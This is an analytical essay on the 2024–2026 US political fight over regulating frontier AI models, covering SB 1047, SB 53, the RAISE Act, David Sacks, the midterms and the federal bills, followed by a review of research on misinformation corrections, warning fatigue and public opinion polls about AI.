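Lawmakers heard most of these arguments between 2024 and 2026, as American politicians fought over whether states could regulate the most powerful AI models. The fight began in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based. Congress had passed no general law on AI, so any rules California made for these companies would in practice have covered much of the industry.

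### California's SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047 for models that cost more than $100 million to train. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would have had to be able to turn these models off and to submit safety plans to the state's attorney general, who could have held them liable if their models caused harm. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024.

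Wiener warned of catastrophe, but he kept to crimes that people already attempt. He told KQED that large models could make it easier to shut down the electric grid or build a chemical weapon, and added, "It's not science fiction at all." This claim is much narrower than the extinction statement of 2023 and easier to test, since researchers can measure how much a model helps someone plan an attack.

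Opponents replied that the risks were speculative. Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley in Congress, wrote to Wiener that August that his bill focused on hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored demonstrable ones such as discrimination and deepfakes. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna had drawn the same contrast a year earlier to call for more regulation. Lofgren used the argument that existential risks are a distraction to oppose the strongest bill under consideration, though she wasn't against regulating AI in general.

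Governor Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a company used its model for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science", and pointed out that he had signed over a dozen bills on specific, known risks in the previous 30 days. But he did not adopt the argument of opponents who called the risks speculative. He rejected the view that there was "no problem here to solve", and agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

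His complaint about size is a reason for a broader bill, because legislators can extend a law that misses dangerous small models. Later events gave his complaint some support, since the attackers British officials described in autumn 2026 were using cheap open models and resold access. But new abilities usually appear first in the most expensive models, so rules for those models can at least give early warning.

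Newsom mentioned near the top of his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and many of Wiener's supporters suspected that the companies had persuaded him to veto the bill. They may have been right, but the message can't settle the question because it contains only the reasons he was willing to state. Wiener complained, in a post quoted by Legal Dive, that companies building a very powerful technology now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers".

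### The moratorium of 2025

Industry allies then tried to block state AI laws through Congress. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters said companies could not follow fifty sets of rules and also stay ahead of China.

Sam Altman told the Senate that month that it would be disastrous for American leadership if companies needed government approval to release their models. At the May 2023 hearing where he warned senators about AGI, he had proposed a federal agency to license powerful models. His reason for changing position is not on the record. Someone who thinks the earlier warning was marketing will say that it had served its purpose, but it is at least as likely that Altman adjusted to a new president who disliked regulation.

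On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, led the effort and said that states had to be free to protect children and musicians until Congress did so. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the House bill, said she had not known it contained the moratorium, and objected that nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years. Blackburn's stated reasons did not depend on whether superintelligence was near or a fantasy. The biggest vote of the dispute is therefore little evidence that either alarm or debunking decided the outcome.

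### David Sacks and the executive order

Five weeks later, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, David Sacks, wrote on X that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprints the post in full. He wrote that the doomers had predicted a "rapid take-off", in which the leading model would improve itself and leave all the others behind. Instead, he said, the best models had similar scores, kept overtaking one another and were becoming more specialised. They also needed people to set their goals and check their work, so he thought predictions of mass job loss were "as overhyped as AGI itself".

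Sacks was right that no company had pulled far ahead. *AI 2027* had predicted a bigger lead for the top company in late 2025 than it turned out to have, as its authors later conceded. But the scenario placed the take-off in 2027, so the lack of one in August 2025 could not refute it. Sacks himself allowed for a later change when he wrote that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change", but his opening sentence left out that caution. His argument also didn't answer Wiener's, because if five companies have models that can help someone attack the electric grid, an attacker has more models to choose from.

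In November 2025 Sacks shifted his criticism from the forecasts to the people who made them. Fortune (2025) reported his claim that public distrust of AI came from a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" funded by effective altruists. Effective altruists have spent a great deal on warnings about AI, but that doesn't show the warnings persuaded the public. Many of the people who have since voted against AI were objecting to a data centre near their homes, which a campaign about extinction doesn't easily explain.

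Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025, after Congress declined to put a similar ban into a defence bill. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states. He also asked Sacks to help draft a federal law to override state ones. A president can't repeal a state law, so the order worked mainly as a threat. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach* described it as a challenge to the will of voters "from California to South Dakota", and predicted that both parties would campaign on it.

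Sacks's August post does not mention state laws, so any claim that his argument about take-off produced the order would be an inference. Trump's stated reason for the order was the race with foreign adversaries, which he said American companies could win only if they were free of cumbersome regulation.

### The same claim on opposite sides

People who wanted opposite things used scepticism about AGI to make their case. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, wants governments to act now. It argues that the supposed race to AGI gives them "an excuse to sit on their hands" while present systems have profound effects on their citizens. *Cutting Through the AI Hype* (Coyne, 2026), a University of Michigan policy brief, turns the same scepticism into advice for public bodies considering buying AI. They should ask what independent evidence supports the seller's claims,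 whether a simpler process would do the job, and what happens if the tool fails. Sacks also thought AGI was overhyped, but he concluded that the market was working well.

AI Now, Coyne and Sacks agree about AGI, so their disagreement must have another source. AI Now and Coyne think existing systems already do serious harm, while Sacks was more worried about government censorship and monopoly. A legislator persuaded that AGI is far off still has to decide who is right about the present.

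People on both sides also charged that alarm about AI serves large companies. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that talk of catastrophe can support licensing and expensive compliance rules that small developers can't afford, which would entrench the leading laboratories. They want governments to hold those laboratories to existing law. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, lists the belief that regulation "entrenches incumbents" among the views of Leading the Future, a campaign network funded by venture capitalists and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Brockman's funding is hard to reconcile with the theory, since OpenAI is one of the incumbents that regulation is supposed to protect. Anthropic has supported stricter rules, so the theory may fit Anthropic better than OpenAI.

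Both sides also used the promise of winning the AI race with China. Leading the Future says that regulation helps China, and in January 2026 Fortune (2026) reported Sacks's warning that pessimism about AI could lose America the race. But Dario Amodei has used the same rivalry to argue for export controls on advanced chips, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman, published an essay in December 2026 titled "Republicans can help America win the AI race safely". Hardly anyone says what winning would mean, so nobody can show that a given law has made America lose. Opponents of a law could more usefully estimate how many weeks it would delay a model.

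In August 2026 David Sacks accused Anthropic's Dario Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues. In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, Kahn (2026) replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. That is a fair answer to the slogan, but the success of regulated industries doesn't show that a new AI regulator would be quick.

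Companies building data centres also promised that AI would help make the future sustainable. Luccioni and LaCroix quote Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who said in 2026 that the world would use "a lot more fossil fuel" within four or five years, but that people who wanted a sustainable future should "lean into AI". They object that the programs most useful for climate research are mostly predictive ones, many times smaller than the language models that the new data centres run. Huang's promise relies on using the word "AI" for both kinds of program.

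### What the states passed

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts to advise him on frontier models. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill, was one of the group's leaders. In June 2025 the group recommended that the state require more openness from developers. Wiener drew on its report for a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. This is the best-documented case of influence in the dispute, because readers can trace it from the demand for evidence to the report and then to the law.

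New York and Illinois followed. The details in the table, except those on SB 1047, come from The Paypers' "New York RAISE Act" (November 2026) and Morrison Foerster's "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (July 2026).

| Bill | Outcome | Main duties of large developers |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed in September 2024 | Submit safety plans to the attorney general; be able to shut models down; face liability for harm |
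| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours; pay up to $1 million for a first violation |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Undergo an independent audit every year from 2028 |

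The new laws require less than SB 1047 would have, but they cover the same subject. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. So the people who called such risks speculative helped to weaken the duties but did not keep catastrophe out of the law. Trump's order did not stop the states either. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act within days of the order, and Illinois acted seven months later.

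Luccioni and LaCroix argue that policy meant to govern "AI" will "systematically (and necessarily) fail" if the word does not refer to one class of technologies. These laws largely avoid the problem. California's, for example, applies its main duties to companies that earn over $500 million a year and train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a court can apply that test without deciding what intelligence is. Their objection to the computing threshold is stronger. President Biden's 2023 order used the same threshold, and they say the threshold was out of date almost as soon as he signed the order. Newsom had made a similar objection to SB 1047, but he later signed a law that relies partly on computing power.

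### AI in the November 2026 midterms

Two of the main lawmakers behind these laws ran for Congress. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* reported in October 2025 that Wiener and Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, had announced their campaigns within a week of each other.

By then AI companies and investors were funding super PACs, groups that may spend unlimited sums on elections. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that Leading the Future wanted light regulation and one national rulebook that would override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. Its rival, Public First, wanted stronger safeguards and had significant backing from Anthropic. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, adds that Anthropic gave millions to a non-profit linked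 to Public First on condition that the money not go to elections, while Amodei personally gave $1 million to the network.

The two networks' biggest fight was over Bores, an author of the RAISE Act, in the Democratic primary for a seat in New York City. Sledge counts $21.3 million spent for and against him, more than two fifths of everything the networks put into primaries. Stan's figures are slightly higher, with about $15 million from Public First for Bores and over $8.1 million from Leading the Future against him. Leading the Future helped to defeat Bores, who came second, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also supported regulation and had campaigned on AI safety.

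After that, the industry's network mostly avoided close races. The most it spent on a competitive seat was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Commentators disagree about how much AI contributed to the Democrats' victory in both houses. Chow credits anger over data centres with helping them win (*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, 2026), and The Information attributes the result at least partly to anxiety about AI and technology (*Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech*). Hashim, however, thinks AI decided votes only in some local races and ballot measures (*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, 2026). Irwin, Hashim and Ford take a middle view, suggesting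 that AI probably contributed to concerns that did decide votes, such as the economy and corruption (*Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, 2026).

Hashim's view fits the evidence best, because in a landslide almost any theory about the winners looks right. Gage reports that all 11 targets of two groups campaigning against AI's allies lost, and that 56% of voters in an exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. But the targets might have lost anyway, and voters can call an issue crucial without having changed sides over it. The losses of the industry's candidates are also hard to interpret. White (2026) reports in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* that the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI money lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. That count combines two industries, and most of the Republicans backed by either AI network lost too.

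The local ballot measures are much easier to interpret. Voters in ten states decided 41 questions about data centres and went against the industry in 40 of them. But the results don't show whether voters were worried about electricity bills, noise or AI itself, and opponents presumably put the measures on the ballot where they expected to win.

### The bills before Congress

In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) reads the election as a vote for guardrails and argues that Democrats can't wait until 2028 to deliver them. Lori Trahan is a Democratic congresswoman with her own bill, so she has a reason to find a mandate in the results. The ballot measures give her a mandate for limits on data centres, but they provide much less evidence of how voters want Congress to test models.

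Hers is one of three major federal proposals that Transformer compared in "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws:

- Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which is the kind of rule that Altman proposed in 2023 and opposed in 2025.
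- The SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions.

None of them is law, and Trump would have to sign any that passed.

### Opposing hype or correcting it

Chowdhary, Zhang and Green (2026) argue in *Deconstructing AI Hype* that the trouble with hype is that it helps the industry gather power and money, spread its products and escape democratic control, not that it is inaccurate. They think that correcting claims and teaching people what AI can and can't do will not stop this, so they recommend "contestation", which means undermining the promoters' legitimacy and building organised groups strong enough to demand something else.

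Hagen Blix and Ingeborg Glimmer reach a similar conclusion in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, using wages as an example. When an executive says that AI will soon replace office workers, critics call this an advertisement. Blix and Glimmer reply that it may be an advertisement to investors, but it is a threat to workers. An employer can use it to hold down pay even if the software is mediocre, just as cheap furniture took much of the market from better furniture. Proving that the software is mediocre then doesn't help the worker much, though a union contract might.

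The data-centre votes are the best evidence that contesting AI can work. Residents won 40 local contests without first settling whether language models can reason or when AGI will arrive. The Senate's 99 votes against the moratorium also came from an alliance whose members disagreed about almost everything else to do with AI.

But organised opponents still rely on facts. Blix and Glimmer concede that pushing back against false claims "is and remains important", and their own argument about wages includes the factual claim that companies will accept worse work if it is cheap enough. Klarna accepted worse work for a while, then had to hire people again. Blix and Glimmer also write that language models are inherently unable to tell truth from nonsense. Anyone who repeated that to a legislator in 2026 would have had to explain the mathematical proofs. Even a call to resist AI from the activist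 site Waging Nonviolence (2026) tells readers on the left that revulsion is not enough and "becoming fluent in the details is paramount".

Critics make inaccurate claims too. Luccioni and LaCroix, who ask for precise language, cite METR's 2025 finding that AI slowed open-source programmers down as evidence about AI at work. They do not mention the newer results in that passage, though these were nine months old when their paper appeared. They also call the programmers "AI developers". A lobbyist could use a mistake like this to discredit a sound argument about data centres in the same paper.

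In *VET* (2026), Meredith Ringel Morris, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, makes the fullest case that the public and policymakers need accurate claims about AI. She sorts what people say about AI by whether they think it is good or bad, how well they think it works, and how fast they expect it to advance and spread. She identifies a different danger in each of four common positions.

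| Position | Good or bad? | How capable? | How fast? | Danger, according to Morris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hype | Good | Very | Fast | People trust AI too much |
| Doom | Bad | Very | Fast | People reject safe and useful tools |
| Denial | Bad | Barely | Slow | People ignore a technology that works |
| Normalcy | Neutral to good | Moderately | Slow | Governments prepare too late |

Morris is less convincing when she says that the critics she classes as deniers seem to contradict themselves by calling AI both ineffective and harmful, since a system can work badly and also be dangerous, as Stiefel told Casey Newton. Her point about speed is more useful to legislators because speed affects how a law should be written. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed, which would be mid-2028 if Congress passed it in January 2027. That is soon enough if Arvind Narayanan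 and Sayash Kapoor are right that AI will take decades to transform society, but too late if *AI 2027* is right that AI will be able to replace a company's human researchers in 2027. Even if a movement wins the votes to pass such a law, its drafters still have to judge which forecast to plan for.

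## What experiments and surveys show about warnings, corrections and fatigue

Lawmakers, campaigners and critics of hype all rely on assumptions about their audience. They may assume that people will accept a correction, that repeating a false story spreads it, or that people stop listening after too many warnings. Researchers have tested all three assumptions, but mostly with claims about vaccines, politics and the weather. Far fewer experiments have used claims about AI.

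### Whether a correction changes minds

In 2023 Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín of the University of Pennsylvania published an analysis of experiments on misinformation about science, including vaccines and climate change. It combined 74 experiments with about 60,000 participants, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Research Identifies Factors That Make Correcting Misinformation About Science More Successful*. They wrote that attempts to debunk such misinformation were, "on average, not successful". After they corrected some coding errors, the average effect was d = 0.11 (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.26). The statistic d is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual answers, and researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

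Chan and Albarracín's average was low because it mixed two different measurements. In *Meaningless Means #4*, Simmons (2025) illustrates the problem with a hypothetical experiment in which a false claim raises people's belief by 40 points and a correction then lowers it by 20. Chan and Albarracín's method counts the 20 points removed as a success and the 20 that remain as a failure, and averages them to zero. Simmons compares this to a dieter who hopes to lose ten pounds, loses five and concludes that the diet did nothing.

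When Simmons separated the two measurements, he found that corrections reduced false beliefs by d = 0.48 but left a remaining misinformation effect of d = 0.39. Chan and Albarracín put the reduction itself at d = 0.39. If they are right, the average person who has read a correction believes the false claim less strongly than about 65% of people who have not read one.

Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, made the same criticism in the journal that had published the meta-analysis. They estimated that 35% of the papers citing it had used it as evidence that corrections do little or nothing. Chan and Albarracín (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, checked the same 52 papers and found only six that had done so. They defended the pooling on the ground that only 28% of the experiments had measured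 both effects. They also suspected that researchers leave failed corrections unpublished, which would make 0.39 too high. That is a good reason to be cautious about that figure, but averaging it with a number that may be biased the other way doesn't fix it.

A correction therefore usually removes part of a false belief. Simmons advises against quoting any of these averages, including his own, because the experiments differ so much. PsyPost's *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* reports that checking the dates and numbers in a conspiracy theory worked better than encouraging general scepticism, and that some attempts at debunking seemed to strengthen the belief. If the same is true of claims about AI, Thomas Bloom was right to keep his correction of OpenAI's first Erdős claim narrow.

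This research is less useful for answering forecasts. In the experiments, someone who knows that a claim is false tells the participants so. The statistic about 95% of AI pilots can be corrected in this way, but nobody in 2025 could have known that the events in *AI 2027* would not happen.

### Repeating a claim to refute it

Cory Doctorow had to repeat the Air Force drone story to deny it. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people rate a statement as truer if they have seen or heard it before. A 2010 review by Alice Dechêne and colleagues estimated the effect at roughly d = 0.4 to 0.5. But a correction also denies the claim it repeats, so these results don't show that debunking spreads falsehoods.

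In 2023 Toby Prike and colleagues tested corrections in three experiments with 1,156 people. Some participants read a correction of a false claim they had not seen before, while others read neither the claim nor the correction. Those who read the correction did not rely more on the false claim in their reasoning, either immediately or a week later. In the third experiment, the researchers found mixed evidence that a correction could backfire when people had reason to distrust it.

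None of the claims in these experiments concerned AI, but the results suggest that Doctorow did little harm. The risk is probably greater when people already consider the critic biased or see only a headline that leaves out the denial.

### When people doubt true claims too

A correction can succeed and still have an unwanted effect. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (2024), Hoes, Aitken and colleagues report experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong in the autumn of 2022. Each participant saw two posts on an imitation Facebook page. Depending on the group, these contained fact-checks, tips for judging news, or news stories about misinformation. A control group saw none of these. Everyone then rated the accuracy of two invented false statements and three true ones on a scale from 1 to 4.

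The table gives the American results, compared with the control group. A dash means that the effect was not statistically significant.

| What participants saw | Fall in belief in false statements | Rise in doubt about true statements |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-check that stresses who made the claim | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Fact-check that stresses the claim itself | 0.37 | – |
| Tips for spotting fake news | 0.14 | – |
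| Tips for spotting biased news | – | 0.10 |
| News story about misinformation | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| The same, adding that misinformation is not widespread | 0.27 | 0.13 |

In Poland the results were reversed. The fact-check that stressed the claim made people doubt true statements, by 0.16, and the one that stressed the speaker did not. The experiments therefore don't clearly support attacking the claim and leaving the speaker out of it. Hoes and colleagues found almost no significant differences between the paired versions, so the contrast may be due to chance. In Hong Kong none of the interventions had a significant effect.

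The first fact-check reduced belief in false statements by about three times as much as it increased doubt about true ones. But people meet far more true claims than false ones. If every claim matters equally, the fact-check does more harm than good when less than about 23% of the claims a person meets are false. The share is probably well below that in ordinary news. It may well be above that among the most dramatic claims about AI, but nobody has measured it.

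When Hoes and colleagues questioned the American participants again a week later, both the benefit and the harm had disappeared. One debunking article is therefore unlikely to make anyone permanently cynical, but the experiment didn't test the effect of reading such articles regularly for years.

People already lean towards doubt about news. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, combined 67 articles on how 194,438 people from 40 countries judged news. Participants could tell true stories from false ones fairly well (d = 1.12), but they were better at recognising false stories as false than true stories as true (d = 0.32). Advice can add to this doubt. *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism* reports that advice meant to protect Americans from inaccurate cancer news also made them more suspicious of accurate news.

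Being able to tell good claims from bad ones is more useful than being hard to convince. A person who rejects every claim will never fall for hype, but will also miss all the real advances and dangers. Someone who had learned only that OpenAI exaggerates would have been right to doubt its first Erdős claim but wrong to doubt its second.

Researchers disagree about whether training can teach this skill. One method, inoculation or "prebunking", uses games and short videos to show people common manipulation tricks before they encounter them. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, describes two earlier analyses in which the training had only made people more sceptical of everything. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026), in *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*, then examined 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found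 that people became better at telling reliable from unreliable news without becoming more sceptical overall. The meta-analysis uses much more evidence than the critics had, but Stafford notes that the method's proponents were analysing their own experiments.

### Which warnings move people

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find which were most likely to make people sign a petition or contact a politician. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the messages and picked the most and the least compelling.

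Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst. Trippenbach and colleagues overstate this last result when they write in their abstract that existential risk came last "across all demographics". In the body of the paper, it ranks last or second-to-last for most groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The researchers work in advocacy and campaigning. Two are at the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk, one is at the agency Blue State and one is at the Centre for Future Generations. They say they were among those "moved to action" by early warnings of mortal danger, so they had no obvious reason to want extinction to come last. But they also argue for campaigns about everyday harms, a strategy the result supports.

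The method also limits what the result can show. Because participants had to choose between messages, some theme had to come last even if all six were persuasive. There was no control group, and nobody had to sign anything. Each theme had only three messages, so one message could change a theme's score considerably. The mental health theme scored badly largely because of a message about an AI therapist. Without it, the theme's average rose to zero, meaning that people chose the other two messages as best about as often as worst. A better message about extinction might have changed that theme's score too.

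Forced choices and ratings can give quite different results for the same public. In a September 2026 poll, eight in ten Americans said the government should prioritise keeping AI under human control, and the same share said this about protecting workers. People can consider loss of control very important and still find a message about jobs a better reason to contact a politician. The 40 local votes against data centres fit this pattern, since the voters were deciding about buildings near their homes.

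Trippenbach and colleagues offer psychological reasons why warnings of extinction fail, including people's reluctance to think about death and their poor grasp of exponential growth, but their experiment doesn't test any of these. They also note that Americans rarely searched Google for "AI regulation" until late August 2025, when news reports linked chatbots to young people's suicides. This suggests that a story about an identifiable person attracts more interest than a statement signed by experts, although the timing alone can't prove it.

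*The limits of alarm* (Rodon, Guinjoan and Estruch-Garcia, 2026) tested whether more frightening climate forecasts increase support for action. Each of 3,019 people in Spain saw one of six forecasts for 2100, ranging from 1.5°C of warming and 15% more extreme weather events to 4°C and 200% more. They rated from 0 to 10 their support for state funding of measures such as renewable energy plants, and their willingness to pay higher taxes for them. Support was about the same whichever forecast they had seen. A second experiment, with 3,997 people, kept the warming at 2.5°C and varied the type of disaster mentioned. References to floods, heatwaves or torrential rain made no significant difference, while those to wildfires and droughts had effects in opposite directions.

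The first experiment shows that extra alarm added nothing, but it doesn't show that warnings are useless, because it compared worse forecasts with a mild one rather than with no forecast. Spaniards had also heard about climate change for years, and only 2% denied that it was happening. Opinions about AI are newer and may be easier to change, and a scenario set two years ahead could affect people more than one set in 2100. Still, the idea that a grimmer story would win more support for AI laws needs testing before anyone relies on it.

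### False alarms and early ones

Tornado warnings provide some of the best evidence on false alarms, because about three quarters of those issued in the United States are followed by no tornado. In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared casualties from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. Tornadoes killed and injured more people where false alarms had been more common. An increase of one standard deviation in the share of warnings that were false alarms was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. People had probably stopped taking shelter, but the study measured casualties, not what people did.

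Surveys give a less clear answer. JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues surveyed 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States for a study published in 2019. People's impressions of how often warnings were wrong were unrelated to the actual record in their county, and that record did not predict whether they said they would take shelter. Both studies may be right, since people don't always do what they say in a survey.

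Failing to warn can also reduce trust. In 2015 Joseph Ripberger and colleagues reported that people who thought the weather service often missed tornadoes trusted it less, as did people who thought it raised many false alarms. People who trusted it less also had a weaker intention to respond to the next warning. This is relevant to critics of AI alarm, because a critic who says there is nothing to worry about can be wrong in the same way as a forecaster who misses a tornado.

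Warnings about AI take longer to check than tornado warnings. A tornado warning usually expires within an hour, and by evening people know whether it was right. The extinction statement of 2023 gave no date, and Evan Hubinger's estimate covers a decade, so nobody can yet count either as a false alarm. An AI warning can also come too early without being wrong. Someone who had learned from OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 in 2019 to ignore warnings about misuse would have been badly prepared for the attacks of autumn 2026.

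"Early, not wrong" is also a convenient excuse, because people can say it about any failed prediction. People who issue warnings can avoid needing it by stating a date and a probability beforehand. A 2015 study by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn provides some experimental support for giving probabilities. Participants had to decide when to treat roads against ice. Slightly reducing the number of false alarms made little difference to their decisions, but telling them the probability of freezing improved their decisions and increased their trust in the advice.

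### Whether anyone has measured fatigue

Many people are tired of the news in general. The Reuters Institute's Digital News Report for 2025, which covered 48 countries and territories, found that 40% of people sometimes or often avoided the news, up from 29% in 2017. Among those who avoided it, 39% blamed its effect on their mood and 31% said the amount of news wore them out. These figures cover all news, so they don't show how many people are tired of hearing about AI, which no published survey seems to have measured.

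Matt Shumer's essay and Jacob Coxon's resignation post both got very large view counts, which is some evidence that the public hasn't stopped paying attention. But view counts don't measure how many people read the posts, and people who are interested in a resignation might not want to read yet another article about whether AI is a bubble.

Nobody appears to have measured the workload or burnout of critics either. The evidence consists of individual accounts, such as those of Doctorow, who argued about cryptocurrency for two years; Giada Pistilli, who faced audience questions about conscious machines; and Lawrence Chan, who wrote 4,000 words on Apple's puzzles. Their accounts of their own exhaustion are credible, but critics who speak up about it may not be typical. Nor has anyone established whether critics burn out faster than safety researchers or the engineers whose products they criticise.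 A study could cheaply find out how much time refutation takes by having a few dozen people from each group record their working hours for a month.

### What the polls show

Pew Research Center has the longest useful series of American polls. Since 2021 it has asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited or more concerned. The percentages are from its report *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), and the survey dates are from the question list published with that report.

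| Survey | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Nearly all the change came in the eight months after December 2022. The pause letter and the extinction statement appeared in that period, but so did other things that could have worried people. Millions tried ChatGPT for the first time, OpenAI released GPT-4, and newspapers wrote about cheating students, lost jobs and chatbots that made up facts. The extinction warnings may have contributed, since such headlines raised concern in Hoes and Gilardi's experiment, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the change they caused.

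The flat line after 2023 is just as hard to interpret. Three years of hype, warnings and rebuttals might have changed nobody's mind, or they might have pushed people in different directions. Some evidence supports the second possibility, since concern fell by nine points among Republicans and rose among Democrats between 2023 and 2025. A change in party loyalties or in the government's attitude to AI may therefore have mattered more than any argument about the technology.

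Concern hasn't kept people from using AI. For *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February. About half (49%) used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, though Pew had changed the wording of the question. But 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and only 16% expected a positive one. People under 30 were the most pessimistic, and 48% of them expected a negative effect. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also found rising use and worsening opinions in March. These figures give little support to boosters who think people will stop worrying once they try the tools. Critics also can't assume that worried people have accepted their arguments, because some may simply have disliked what they saw when they used AI.

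Most Americans also think AI is moving too fast. Gottfried and colleagues at Pew put the share at 63% in February 2026. YouGov's *More expect artificial intelligence (AI) to affect the economy negatively than positively* (2026) reports 71% in a poll from early May. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports 64% in an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from late September, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans holding that view. These figures can't be read as a trend because the pollsters worded the question differently, and Pew let people answer that they were not sure, which 16% did.

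Opinion outside the United States is usually less negative. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports the results of asking Pew's question about concern and excitement in 25 countries in 2025. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited. Roughly half were more concerned in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece. Three of those five are not English-speaking countries, which one would not expect if American arguments about hype and doom were the main cause of concern. Some specific fears are shared across countries. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports that in a 2026 Pew survey of 37 countries, more people expected AI to destroy jobs than to create them.

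To find out how warnings and rebuttals affect public opinion, researchers would have to question the same people repeatedly and record what they had read. AP-NORC began a poll about two weeks after Coxon's September 2026 post about extinction. The share of people who thought AI was moving too fast was within a point of Pew's figure from February. This is weak evidence that the post changed little, because the two pollsters asked different questions and sampling error alone could hide a shift of two or three points. Asking the same people the same question just before and just after 8 September would have given a much better answer.
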